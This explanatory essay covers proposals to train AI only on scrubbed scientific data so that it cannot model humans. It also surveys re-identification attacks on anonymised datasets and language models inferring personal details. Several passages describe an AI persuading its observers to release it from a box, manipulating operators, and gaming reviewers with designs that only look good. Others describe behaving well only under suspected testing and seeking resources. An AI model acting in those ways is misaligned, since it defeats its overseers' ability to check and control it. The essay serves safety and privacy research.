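# Can an AI Trained on Scrubbed Scientific Data Still Infer Humans and the World?

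## Why train an AI on science with people removed, and what would count as a leak?

Some AI safety researchers, who study how to keep powerful AI systems from causing harm, have proposed training an advanced AI only on science and mathematics, leaving out people and their world. Its training data would cover physics, chemistry, geometry and perhaps some molecular biology, but would include no novels, newspapers or chat logs. Ideally, the system would never learn what a human being is. The researchers hope it could still design a better battery but would lack the knowledge needed to deceive or manipulate its users.

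A current AI model starts as a huge set of adjustable numbers. Training gradually changes those numbers so that the model gets better at predicting or solving the examples in its *training corpus*, the text, problems and measurements that its developers feed it. The best-known chatbots train on a large part of the public internet, so they learn a good deal about human psychology along with everything else. The proposal is to train a model, here called the *learner*, on a scrubbed scientific corpus instead. *Scrubbing* means removing or rewriting every passage that refers to humans or to the world outside the chosen scientific domain.

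Scrubbing a paper on a new superconductor would keep the compound's formula, its resistance at each temperature and the derivation that explains the curve. It would cut the authors' names, their university, the grant that paid for the work and the opening paragraph about power lines. These are *direct references*, which name or describe people, places, societies or events. An *indirect trace* is harder to catch because it is a feature of the remaining text that gives evidence about humans without mentioning them. For example, the paper's numbers are in base ten, which is probably related to our having ten fingers. A *leak* is anything the learner can infer about humans or their world from the scrubbed corpus, however it makes the inference.

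Developers already filter narrower subjects out of training data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons before training. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer method that removes individual tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. Humanity is a much broader subject than these weapons and appears in nearly every document.

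### Where the idea comes from

The worry about information getting *into* an AI predates the current generation of chatbots. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers asked how people could check a machine more intelligent than themselves before giving it access to the world. He suggested building the machine inside a virtual world, simulated on a computer, and watching how it behaves there. He called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity", where a singularity is a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. He had already presented the idea in a 2009 talk, and a blog report, *the leakproof singularity* (2009), lists his rules: create the AI in simulated worlds, give it no exit and no external input, and go slowly.

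Chalmers then argued that a perfect seal is impossible, or at least pointless. A machine that has no effect on us is useless to us, and as soon as we observe it, information has leaked out. The people observing it can also release it, so a machine that can persuade them can get out. If it can talk to them, it can promise to cure diseases and end poverty. Even if it can't, a superintelligence with access to human texts could model much of our psychology and act in whatever way would make its observers release it. So the designers have to stop information about themselves from getting in.

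Here too, Chalmers thought designers could succeed only in part, because people would have built the virtual world and a clever inhabitant could draw inferences from its design. Designers should therefore minimize quirks and any hint that the world was designed. Even so, a superintelligence might find hints they had missed, or plan an escape merely because designers might exist. He concluded that the ideal is out of reach for a superintelligence but worth approximating with the weaker systems that come before it.

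Chalmers could give the virtual world in his box any physics he liked, but a scrubbed corpus has to keep real physics if the AI trained on it is to help with real batteries. This difference matters a lot because real physics is already a large part of the truth about the world the AI's makers live in.

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved the discussion from boxes to what the AI has learned. They observed that most safety research was heading towards giving AI more knowledge of people, usually by having it learn what humans want from their approval, statements or behaviour. This gives the AI a *human model*, a learned representation that lets it predict what people think, want or do. Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more practical work on safe systems that have no human model. They also pointed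 out that an AI trained in a virtual world generated by an algorithm seems much less likely to end up with one than an AI trained on human text and video.

A year later, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) gave the proposal its current name, "STEM AI". It described training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and using transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting a model's inner workings, to make sure the model isn't reasoning about anything outside that domain. Hubinger's version therefore has a second safeguard, because people using these tools are supposed to notice if the scrubbing fails.

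Related proposals restrict AI in other ways. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), describes a hypothetical AI that is very good with material objects and technology but has some internal bar against modelling minds in detail. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023) proposes a milder restriction, removing only documents about how AI models work and how people catch misbehaving ones. It acknowledges that an AI that knows nothing is very safe but useless, and suggests that removing a little knowledge could make an AI much safer with almost no loss of ability. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* proposes a system whose central component is meant to model the world as it is. Its developers never train that component to act in the world, so its safety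 is supposed to come from a lack of goals rather than a lack of knowledge.

### What ignorance of people would buy

The most obvious gain is protection against manipulation, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. The report adds that researchers disagree about where legitimate persuasion ends. An AI might manipulate its operators, hide what it is doing or break into systems they believe are secure. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a good psychological model makes all of this much easier, because the AI can then predict which mistakes people are likely to make and which loopholes they will overlook. They also think that systems for predicting people and systems for manipulating them have very similar designs, so a fairly small error could turn one into the other. Hubinger makes the slightly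 weaker claim that a STEM AI would not be able to trick us to nearly the same extent.

The argument about checking the AI's work is less obvious. I-beams and bridges aside, it applies to almost anything people might ask an AI to design.

 

Engineers can load a beam until it breaks, but for most designs somebody has to read the proposal and judge it. Kumar and Garrabrant use the example of an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its operators first run it on made-up city data, and it produces a design that looks good, with sensible routes and metrics and arguments to support them. If the AI knows about transit and nothing about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. But if the AI also has a model of what people approve of, the design could instead be a bad one that pleases reviewers, which may well be easier to produce than a good one.

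Kumar and Garrabrant compare checking an AI's output to an exam. The score measures how well a student knows the material if that is what she studied, but if she studied past papers, it increasingly measures how good she is at passing exams. Similarly, a human model raises the *mutual information* between the AI's output and the judgement of the people checking it, meaning that knowing one tells you more about the other, so the check is less independent. Removing the human model doesn't restore full independence, because operators who keep rejecting designs that look wrong, and adjusting the system until its designs look right, are also selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people step in, whereas a system with a human model can aim at approval all the time.

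A bug could also make an AI pursue the exact opposite of its objective. If the objective concerned abstract puzzles, the result may be no worse than many badly solved puzzles, but if it drew on a detailed account of what people value, the AI would work towards what they value least. On this argument, the very worst outcomes depend on information about humans, so a system without that information is less likely to cause them. Kumar and Garrabrant add more speculative reasons, which the case for scrubbing doesn't need, such as the chance that a sufficiently detailed model of a person could itself suffer.

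### What it would cost

Hubinger doubts whether a STEM AI would be useful enough, because confining a system to scientific problems could greatly limit its uses. Still, he thinks the gains from protein folding or nanotechnology alone could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. If people want advanced AI to cure diseases, a STEM AI might be a perfectly good substitute.

This kind of AI is poorly suited to helping make the next AI safe. Its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. Hubinger notes that every other proposal on his list could contribute to alignment research and this one can't. It might even do harm by producing technology that lets more people build powerful AI without making that AI any more likely to be safe. He suggests having the system work on something like whole-brain emulation, which means running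 a detailed copy of a brain on a computer, though he is quite unsure that this would help. A system working on emulating human brains would also probably learn that humans exist.

Some models are already built for science, though their makers weren't trying to hide people from them. The Simons Foundation's *Building an AI That Understands the Universe* (2026) describes Polymathic AI, a project building large models for problems from astrophysics to molecular biology. Its leader, Shirley Ho, started from the complaint that chatbots learn from text, web images and YouTube videos and have no grounding in physical reality. Ho (2026) judges that there is not yet a general scientific model that can reason across the natural sciences. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Jha (2026) argues that systems built for narrow, hard scientific problems have beaten generalist ones within their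 domains, and proposes a family of superhuman specialists trained on curated data. This weakens the objection that narrow training must mean weak performance, but doesn't settle it, because a curated chemistry corpus can still contain a lot of information about chemists.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made a more general version of the objection about performance. He argued that an AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and that picking out the behaviour we want takes a great many *bits* of information about what humans want. A bit is the standard unit of evidence, and one bit halves the number of remaining candidates or doubles the odds of one hypothesis against another. In his view, the most useful systems will be the ones that obtain the most bits and interpret them correctly, and such systems will understand humans very well. Removing the human model would therefore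 limit how useful a system can be.

Kumar and Garrabrant anticipated part of this. They proposed that people translate a useful task into a precise one that doesn't mention humans, and give the AI only that version. They admit that nobody knows how to do this well in complex domains, where any explicit specification tends to leave out something people care about. In a passage headed "Implicit Human Models", they also concede that a task that appears to have nothing to do with people still gives away something about the human purposes behind it. A transit problem is clearly about moving people, but even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever set them, especially if the setters have tuned them to stand in for problems that humans care about. So Shah's bits can enter through the choice of problems, even if none of the problems mentions humans.

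Shah also doubted that anyone would accept the loss. Avoiding human models helps only if nobody builds the more useful kind of system first, which seems to require either very strong global coordination or a single developer far enough ahead to stop everyone else. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the same objection in a comment on Arbital's entry, and added that an AI that becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people probably already has something deeply wrong with it.

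Garrabrant and Shah discussed the question in February 2021 and found that they disagreed largely about oversight. People can give an AI feedback on its results (does the reactor work?) or on its process (was this a sensible way to reason about reactors?). Process feedback lets people correct a system whose methods are going wrong, and Shah expects it to make AI considerably safer. But he granted that it also gives the AI information about the people providing it. He guessed that it might multiply the human information a physics AI receives by ten, a number he said he had made up. For an AI doing sales or marketing, it would add perhaps one per cent, because that work already involves so much human information. Without process feedback, the system has to discover how to reason by something like evolution, and may end up reasoning in ways that nobody can follow.

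Garrabrant replied that keeping a model ignorant of people makes another kind of oversight easier. With enough work, inspectors might learn to tell whether a model is thinking about physics or about people, but he saw no hope of their telling whether it is thinking about people in order to help or to manipulate them. A ban on all thinking about people would therefore be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulative thinking alone. He argued that the plan's risks differ in kind from those of the mainstream approach and that few people were studying them, but he didn't claim that the plan was likely to succeed.

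I find no knockout on either side

Shah and Garrabrant agreed that the approach has a limit. Shah was fairly comfortable with a STEM AI somewhat smarter than humans, but far more frightened of one without any ceiling. A system with goals will tend to seek resources, which gives it a reason to learn about the outside world, and it could learn about the humans there very quickly. Garrabrant did not want to rely on the approach forever either. Chalmers had similarly concluded that his box offers protection for a while, against systems that are not yet overwhelmingly capable.

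### Three grades of leak

If some leakage is unavoidable, it matters what leaks, because some inferences do more damage than others. A learner might infer that it has makers, what kind of beings they are and what their world is like, or particular facts that help to predict them.

**Makers exist.** At this grade, the learner has concluded that somebody assembled its corpus and probably reads its answers. This defeats safety testing. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) explains why in the case of AI agents raised in simulated worlds. An agent that believes its life is a test followed by a reward has a reason to behave well whatever it wants, so observers can no longer infer its aims from its behavior.

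A learner may need little evidence to suspect that it has makers. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that someone selected its corpus, then finds ten independent features that are each twice as likely if someone did. Each feature is only one bit of evidence, but together they multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, so the learner now finds it about as likely as not that it has makers. Cannell puts the risk of escape from his simulations near zero, partly because the agents would lack even the concepts of computation and simulation. A learner with a good education in mathematics would probably have the first concept and could work out the second. But a learner that knows only that it has makers has little idea what to say to them, so most of the protection against manipulation remains.

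**What kind of beings and world.** Here the learner has worked out, say, that its makers are animals with two hands and limited memories, who live in groups on a planet with oxygen in the air. This undermines the hope that bugs will have mild consequences, because the system now represents people in some form, which a faulty objective needs before it can be aimed at them. The learner also knows roughly what lies outside its box, including what its makers need to stay alive. It has some of the knowledge needed for manipulation, since it can infer that beings with limited memories will miss things, though it doesn't yet know which things.

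**Particular facts that help to predict people** would include that reviewers rarely check an appendix, or that they trust a short proof more than a long one. Facts like these defeat the two purposes that matter most to Kumar and Garrabrant, which are protection from manipulation and the independent audit. An author's surname is also a particular fact, but it doesn't belong in this category because it predicts almost nothing about how a reviewer will respond to a reactor design.

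A learner doesn't have to reach these grades in order. If it trained on published proofs, it could absorb a preference for what mathematicians find elegant, and produce work that pleases them, without ever representing the fact that mathematicians exist. It would then have something close to a human model, but an inspector searching its internals for thoughts about people might find none. So scrubbing could fail at the most damaging grade even when it appears to have prevented the mildest.

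The closest existing evidence on how much removing data hides comes from privacy research, where one party deletes the identifying parts of a dataset and another tries to recover them from what is left. Researchers have carried out such attacks on real data and worked out mathematically what it would take to prevent them.

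## How have supposedly anonymous datasets been traced back to people?

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which insured state employees, gave researchers a file of hospital visits. The commission had deleted the patients' names, but each record still included a ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid twenty dollars for the Cambridge voter list, which gave the same three facts beside each voter's name and address. She found the hospital record of the state's governor, William Weld, and sent it to his office.

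*Re-identification* means linking a nameless record to the person it describes. Sweeney's method is a linkage attack, which compares a file that has names with one that doesn't, using the columns they share. The attacker picks a person from the named file and searches the nameless file for records with the same values in those columns. If only one record matches, and nobody else in the population could match it, that record and all the diagnoses and prescriptions in it belong to that person. The named file is the attacker's *auxiliary information*, meaning knowledge from outside the released data.

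Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, calls the shared columns a *quasi-identifier*. A birth date alone identifies nobody because many people share it, but combined with a ZIP code and sex, it often identifies one person. The columns don't have to be demographic. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney points out that any unique combination can identify someone if it appears both in a file with names and in a file without them.

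### The arithmetic of singling someone out

An attacker needs about 28 bits of information to single out one person among 280 million (roughly the US population in 2000), because halving that number 28 times leaves about one. A fact true of a fraction *p* of the population supplies −log₂ *p* bits (Cook, 2017, *Quantifying the information content of personal data*), so sex supplies one bit. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook puts the average ZIP code at 13.8 bits and a full birth date at 14.9, which brings the total to 29.7.

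A ZIP code narrows 280 million people to about 20,000, and sex narrows those to about 10,000. Those 10,000 people are spread over about 30,000 possible birth dates, so there are about three times as many combinations of ZIP code, sex and birth date as there are people.

Having more possible combinations than people doesn't make everybody unique, just as two of 30 schoolchildren may share a birthday even though there are 365 possible dates. If people were distributed at random among equally likely combinations, about 73 per cent of them would have one that nobody else shared. Real populations are less evenly distributed, with students concentrated in college towns, for example, so the true figure should be somewhat lower.

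Using the 1990 census, Sweeney estimated that the combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date was likely to be unique for 216 million of 248 million Americans, or 87 per cent. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the share was 53 per cent, and with the county, 18 per cent. The 87 per cent figure became famous, but Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, could not reproduce it. He got 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could not definitively explain the gap, though he suspected that the coarse ZIP code data in the 1990 census contributed to it.

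Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of it. She divided each ZIP code's residents into age groups and treated everyone in a group as likely to be unique if the group had no more people than there were possible combinations of sex and birth date. For ages 25 to 34, there are 7,300 combinations (two sexes, 365 days, ten years). If a ZIP code had 7,000 residents of that age, the rule would count all of them as unique, but only about 38 per cent would be if their birthdays fell at random.

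Golle instead took the number of people *n* of one sex and one year of birth in a ZIP code, and assumed that births fall evenly over the year, so the chance that a given person shares a birthday with none of the others is (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹. He estimated that 63 per cent of Americans are unique by sex, ZIP code and full date of birth. The share falls to 4.2 per cent with only the month and year of birth, and to 0.2 per cent with only the year.

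The same formula raises a doubt about the Weld case. In the law professor Paul Ohm's account, six people in Cambridge shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only Weld lived in his ZIP code, but these counts covered only people on the voter list. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, showed that the list held 54,805 names when Cambridge had roughly 99,000 residents. An unregistered man with the same birth date and ZIP code could have been the patient. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in that ZIP code, so the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's birthday is (364/365)¹⁷³, or 62 per cent. With slightly different assumptions about the population, Barth-Jones put the chance that the match was right at 62 to 66 per cent.

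This is probably too harsh on Sweeney. The list had already ruled out the other registered men, so only an unregistered man could have made the match wrong. About 35 per cent of Cambridge's voting-age residents were missing from the list. If that held for men of 50, about 60 of them were unregistered, and the chance that none shared Weld's birthday is about 85 per cent. Barth-Jones is right that the rest of the certainty came from the press. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and the press had reported which hospital admitted him, when he left and what the doctors found, so anyone could check the record against the news. Weld confirmed that the records were his, according to Hayes (2014). But he was an unusually easy target, because an attacker looking for a random Cambridge resident would have had no news reports to check.

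### Hiding each person in a group

An obvious defence is to make the quasi-identifiers less precise until several people share every combination of values. A table is *k-anonymous* if each combination of quasi-identifier values in it appears in at least *k* records. In this invented hospital table, *k* is three. The publisher has cut the last digit of each ZIP code and replaced each birth date with its decade.

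| ZIP code | Born | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0213* | 1940–49 | M | heart disease |
| 0213* | 1940–49 | M | heart disease |
| 0213* | 1940–49 | M | heart disease |
| 0213* | 1960–69 | F | asthma |
| 0213* | 1960–69 | F | diabetes |
| 0213* | 1960–69 | F | broken wrist |

Suppose an attacker knows that his neighbour, a man born in 1945, is in the table. He can't tell which of the first three rows is his neighbour's, but all three list heart disease, so he learns the diagnosis without re-identifying any record.

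The women are safer, but only from an attacker who knows nothing else about them. If he knows that a woman born in 1965 has never had asthma, and he saw her playing tennis in the week of her hospital visit, he can rule out two rows and conclude that she has diabetes. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, list too little variety within a group and outside knowledge among the known reasons why k-anonymity does not guarantee privacy.

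They also object to its assumption that the publisher can decide in advance which columns an attacker might know and which are secrets to protect. That is just about feasible for a hospital table with a few demographic columns, but much harder for a list of everything a person has bought, watched or searched for, where any entry could be both sensitive and known to somebody.

### When every column is a clue

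In the summer of 2006, the internet company AOL posted three months of its users' web searches so that academic researchers could study them. According to a complaint by the World Privacy Forum (2006), the release contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts. AOL had replaced each user name with a number. In a statement reproduced in TechCrunch's *AOL* (2006), AOL said it had attached no personally identifiable data to the accounts, but that the queries themselves could sometimes include such data.

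*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how two New York Times reporters traced a user in AOL's search records to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. The user had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, homes sold in a particular subdivision, and several people with the surname Arnold. When the reporters found her, Arnold recognised the searches as hers. They needed no algorithm because AOL had removed the name attached to each record but left direct references to places and people in the searches. The case is therefore mainly evidence about careless scrubbing.

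The case also shows that someone can correctly identify a person from her searches and still draw false conclusions about her. Arnold had searched for hand tremors, dry mouth, bipolar disorder and the effects of nicotine, so a reader might have concluded that she was seriously ill. She told the reporters that she looked things up for her friends, one of whom needed to quit smoking.

The Netflix case is more worrying because the records contained no names or places. In October 2006 the film rental company offered a million-dollar prize for a better way to predict which films its customers would like. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. Each entry contained a film, a score from one to five, a date and a number in place of the subscriber's name. Netflix said that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't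 reliably find themselves in the data, because it was only a sample and the company had altered some of it.

Narayanan and Shmatikov wrote an algorithm to test this. It takes a few things the attacker knows about a target, such as roughly how she rated some films and when, and scores every record in the dataset by how well it fits. Matches on obscure films count for more than matches on popular ones, because fewer people have rated them. The algorithm then compares the two highest scores and declares a match only if they differ by more than one and a half times the standard deviation of all the scores. This last step lets it report that the target isn't in the dataset, which matters because the dataset includes only an eighth of the customers.

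An attacker who had eight film ratings for a subscriber, two of them completely wrong, with dates off by up to two weeks, could single out 99 per cent of subscribers. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68 per cent. Without any dates, six correct ratings out of eight for films outside the 500 most popular were enough for 84 per cent. An attacker with no ratings needs about 19 bits of information to identify a record. Two dated ratings reduce that to about three bits, even for the 32 per cent of subscribers they don't single out.

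Narayanan and Shmatikov attribute this to the *sparsity* of the data. A dataset is sparse if most of its records don't closely resemble any other, and data about tastes and purchases is nearly always sparse. Netflix offered thousands of films, and each subscriber had rated only a small fraction of them. Most had rated the same blockbusters, but 90 per cent had also rated at least five films outside the top 500. For the great majority of subscribers, no other record was even moderately similar.

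Sparsity helps the attacker because each rating he knows rules out most of the remaining wrong records. If each rating rules out nine in ten, the expected number of wrong records left after *m* ratings is 480,189 × (1/10)ᵐ. With eight ratings that is about 0.005, so he can be fairly sure that any remaining record is the right one. The number of ratings he needs grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size, so if Netflix had published records for ten times as many subscribers, he would have needed just one more rating.

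Mistakes in the clues don't protect the target either, because a record that fits six of eight clues still matches far better than the others. For the same reason, the publisher can't hide people by altering a few entries. Narayanan and Shmatikov found two acquaintances in the data and compared their published ratings with the originals. At most 1 of 306 ratings had changed for one, and at most 5 of 229 for the other. If Netflix had added much more noise, it would have damaged the correlations between films that the contestants were supposed to learn from.

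Narayanan and Shmatikov searched the Netflix data for a few dozen strangers who had rated films publicly on the Internet Movie Database. They found two. One matching record scored 28 standard deviations above the runner-up and the other 15, while the gap for nearly everyone else they tried was two or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps of that size are very hard to attribute to chance. One of the records included films that the man had not rated publicly, which they used to guess his politics and religion. Those guesses are weaker evidence than the match, for the reason Thelma Arnold's searches illustrate.

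People's movements are about as distinctive as their tastes. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined fifteen months of mobile phone records for one and a half million people, which placed each person hourly at the nearest antenna. Four randomly chosen points, each a rough place and an hour, were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Making the locations and times less precise helped little, because uniqueness fell as roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so making the data ten times coarser would lower it by only about a fifth. The study measured how many traces were unique but didn't put names to them. To do that, an attacker would still have to learn four points about somebody, though a home, a workplace and a couple of dated photographs might be enough.

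### Recovering individuals from totals

A more cautious publisher might release only averages and counts, not individual records. For years, geneticists comparing people with and without a disease published only how common each genetic variant was in each group. This seemed safe because each figure pooled hundreds or thousands of people.

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer et al., 2008) showed that pooled genetic data can reveal whether a particular person is in the pool. An attacker who already has someone's DNA profile can use the method to test whether that person was in a study's disease group. At each genetic variant, the attacker checks whether the profile is closer to the variant's frequency in the group or in the general population. Each member's DNA shifts the group's frequencies slightly towards that person's own values. The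 shift at any one variant is too small to distinguish from chance, but over many thousands of variants the shifts add up while the chance differences largely cancel. The method could detect a person who had contributed less than a thousandth of the DNA in a mixture. In response, the US National Institutes of Health removed pooled results of this kind from its public websites.

The attack requires somebody else's DNA profile, which few people have. But a trace far too weak to notice in any single number became conclusive when it was present in enough of them.

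A team from the US Census Bureau and elsewhere tried something similar on a far larger scale, working back from the Bureau's 2010 census tables to the people counted in them. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics from that census, many of them for single census blocks, the smallest areas it uses. To hide individuals, it had relied on adding people's records together and on swapping some households' records between places before making the tables.

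In the simplest case, tracing data back to a person takes no skill. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he isn't Hispanic. Anyone can combine these facts into a full description that no single table contains.

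In a larger block, each published count is a sum over unknown records, so it gives one equation that those records must satisfy. A computer can search for a set of complete individual records that satisfies all the equations. For one block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, exactly one set does. It contains only one man aged 67 to 69, who is white, while 12 of the 16 residents are black. Somebody who knew this man's name, address, sex and age could use the reconstructed records to find his recorded race and ethnicity.

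The Bureau's early results caused an argument. A 2021 blog post, *shots taken shots returned regarding the census motivation for using differential privacy*, gives its worst-case figures. An attacker who had the census's list of names and addresses would make 238 million matches, and about 180 million of them, covering 58 per cent of the population, would be right. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) objected that the Bureau had never worked out how many matches to expect by chance, and compared this to a clinical trial without a control group. In their own simulation, chance alone produced most of the matches the Bureau had reported.

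If nearly everyone in a block is white, guessing "white" for each resident will nearly always be correct, even without a reconstruction. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* adds that the Bureau intends people to be able to infer the majority race of a block, so such a correct guess is not a breach. Muralidhar (2022) argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables, and that the Bureau had simply picked one. Ruggles concluded that a private investigator would give up after noticing that most of the reconstructed data was wrong.

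Abowd and colleagues answered Muralidhar by calculating how far any two reconstructions of a block could differ. For 70 per cent of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of residents fits the tables, provided most adults' ages are left in bands. The calculation also answers Ruggles's objection, because an investigator can do it from public data and so know which blocks to trust. The other 30 per cent of blocks hold about two-thirds of the population, so Muralidhar has a point about most people. Even in those blocks the differences are limited, because sex and age band are always exact, and at most a fifth of records nationwide could change.

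To answer the objection about luck, they examined residents whose race and ethnicity differ from the most common in their block. Guessing the most common race and ethnicity would be wrong for all of them. In the blocks with only one solution, 3.4 million such residents were also the only person of their sex and age band, and the attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95 per cent accuracy. That seems a good reply to Ruggles and Van Riper, though it concerns about 1 per cent of the population, far below 58 per cent. So the critics were right about the headline figure, but the method is better than guessing.

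An earlier run by the Bureau used 32 sets of tables and found a single solution for 82.9 million people. Adding two more sets, both about race, raised this number by 14.3 million. Neither set would have seemed dangerous by itself, which matters for anyone who hopes to scrub a large corpus. For 2020 the Bureau moved to differential privacy, a mathematical method that adds controlled noise to the statistics before release.

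### How often do attacks succeed?

These cases have persuaded many people that data cannot be made truly anonymous. Sceptics reply that the datasets in the best-known cases were badly protected, so they don't show how well proper protection works.

US health regulators adopted the Safe Harbor standard partly because of the Weld case. It limits birth dates to the year and ZIP codes to the first three digits, and it allows those digits only where the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. Barth-Jones calculates that Weld would have shared his characteristics with 7,299 other people under this rule. Sweeney herself told a federal advisory group in 2007 that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code could identify about 0.04 per cent of the population.

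In a test for the US health department, which Barth-Jones describes, statisticians also tried a real attack on data that met the standard. They tried to match about 15,000 hospital records of Hispanic patients to an expensive commercial database of named people. The hospital system checked the suspected matches against its own files and found that two were right, or 0.013 per cent of the records.

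*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011), by Khaled El Emam and colleagues, covers fourteen attacks, which on average re-identified about a quarter of the records. The publisher had followed an existing standard in only two of them, and the only one of those on health data was the test that found two patients in 15,000. This suggests that attacks often succeed against poorly protected data but hardly ever against properly protected data. However, the evidence on properly protected data comes from only two attacks, and the average was very uncertain.

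Sweeney's team later identified people in the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA and medical histories. Schneier (2013), in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data*, reports that 579 of them had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and that Sweeney named 241, or 42 per cent. The project confirmed 97 per cent of the names, allowing for nicknames. Barth-Jones's worry about incomplete registers therefore seems to apply more to the people attackers miss than to the accuracy of the names they find. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* called the work important but not an indictment of de-identification. The profiles did contain full birth dates and ZIP codes, which Safe Harbor forbids.

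Arvind Narayanan, of the Netflix study, and his fellow computer scientist Edward Felten replied to the sceptics in *No Silver Bullet* (2014). They objected mainly to the use of success rates. Researchers who demonstrate an attack want to show that it works and stop once they have, so dividing their successes by their attempts measures only how long they kept going. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested only a few dozen film fans because the website's terms of use restricted data collection, and they had warned that their two matches were no basis for estimating the share of users an attacker could find.

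Narayanan and Felten also thought that the sceptics considered too few kinds of attacker. The health department's team compared a whole file with one commercial database. But a jealous former partner may want only one record and know dozens of things about the person in it, and a large data company has many databases to compare. Publishers also can't fix a released dataset when somebody invents a better way to identify people in it, because copies are already in circulation.

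Narayanan and Felten's last and strongest argument is that Safe Harbor makes only a few columns coarse, which does not protect a record with thousands of columns, such as a film history or a year of movements. They knew of no effective way to anonymise location data, and pointed out that the defenders of de-identification they were answering had conceded that it is weak on data of this kind.

Published attacks can't show how common re-identification is, because they aren't a random sample. Failed attacks are less interesting and often go unpublished, and El Emam's team warned that the average it calculated was sensitive to such missing studies. But a blackmailer or an insurer who succeeds has good reason to keep quiet. These biases push in opposite directions, and no one knows which is larger.

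A selected sample can still refute a general claim. Netflix said it had removed all identifying information, but ratings of a few obscure films were enough to identify a subscriber. The health department's test refutes the opposite claim, that any clever person with twenty dollars can identify anyone. The results differ mostly because of how much detail the publisher left in. A Safe Harbor record gives an attacker a year, a sex and a large area, which is perhaps 15 bits of information when he needs 28 to single out one person. A subscriber's 200 film ratings give him many times more than he needs, and nobody has found a way to remove the excess and keep the data useful for predicting ratings.

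## How much can language models recover from text with the names removed?

The attack on Netflix worked because film ratings come in columns that a program can compare. Most writing doesn't, and until recently only a patient human reader could usually work out who had written an anonymous post. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, can now do much of that reading. A scientific corpus is mostly prose, so evidence about what LLMs can recover from text is more relevant to scrubbing than the attacks on tables are.

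Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave the first broad demonstration that language models can infer personal details from text. They read the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and recorded what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, job, income and relationships. Then they gave the same comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5 per cent of the labels that the human readers were fairly sure of. Its accuracy was 98 per cent for sex, 86 per cent for location, 78 per cent for age and 63 per cent for income. Unlike the models, the human readers could use a search engine and see which forum each comment came from.

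In one example, a commuter complains about being stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". The comment contains no place name for a filter to delete, but GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne because it had learned that drivers there use this manoeuvre.

These accuracy figures measure agreement with labels assigned by careful readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true. If a user had lied about her age, both the readers and GPT-4 would have inferred the false age, and GPT-4's answer would have been counted as correct.

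Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial Microsoft tool that blanks out places, dates, ages, organisations and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from 86 per cent to about 55. Across all the attributes they tested, masking cut accuracy by 41 points where the writer had more or less stated the answer, but by only 14 points where the human readers had needed to infer it.

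### From a description to a name

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, went beyond inferring details such as age and home town and tried to identify scientists from interviews they had given. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which an AI interviewer had asked professionals how they use AI. The interviewer had asked the 125 scientists among them to describe a recent research project from first idea to final output.

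Li found 24 interviews that discussed published work, then used a language model with web search to look for the publications. The model reported very high confidence in seven cases. Li compared each with the interview and accepted six. The seventh project seemed to still be under review, so there was no paper to find.

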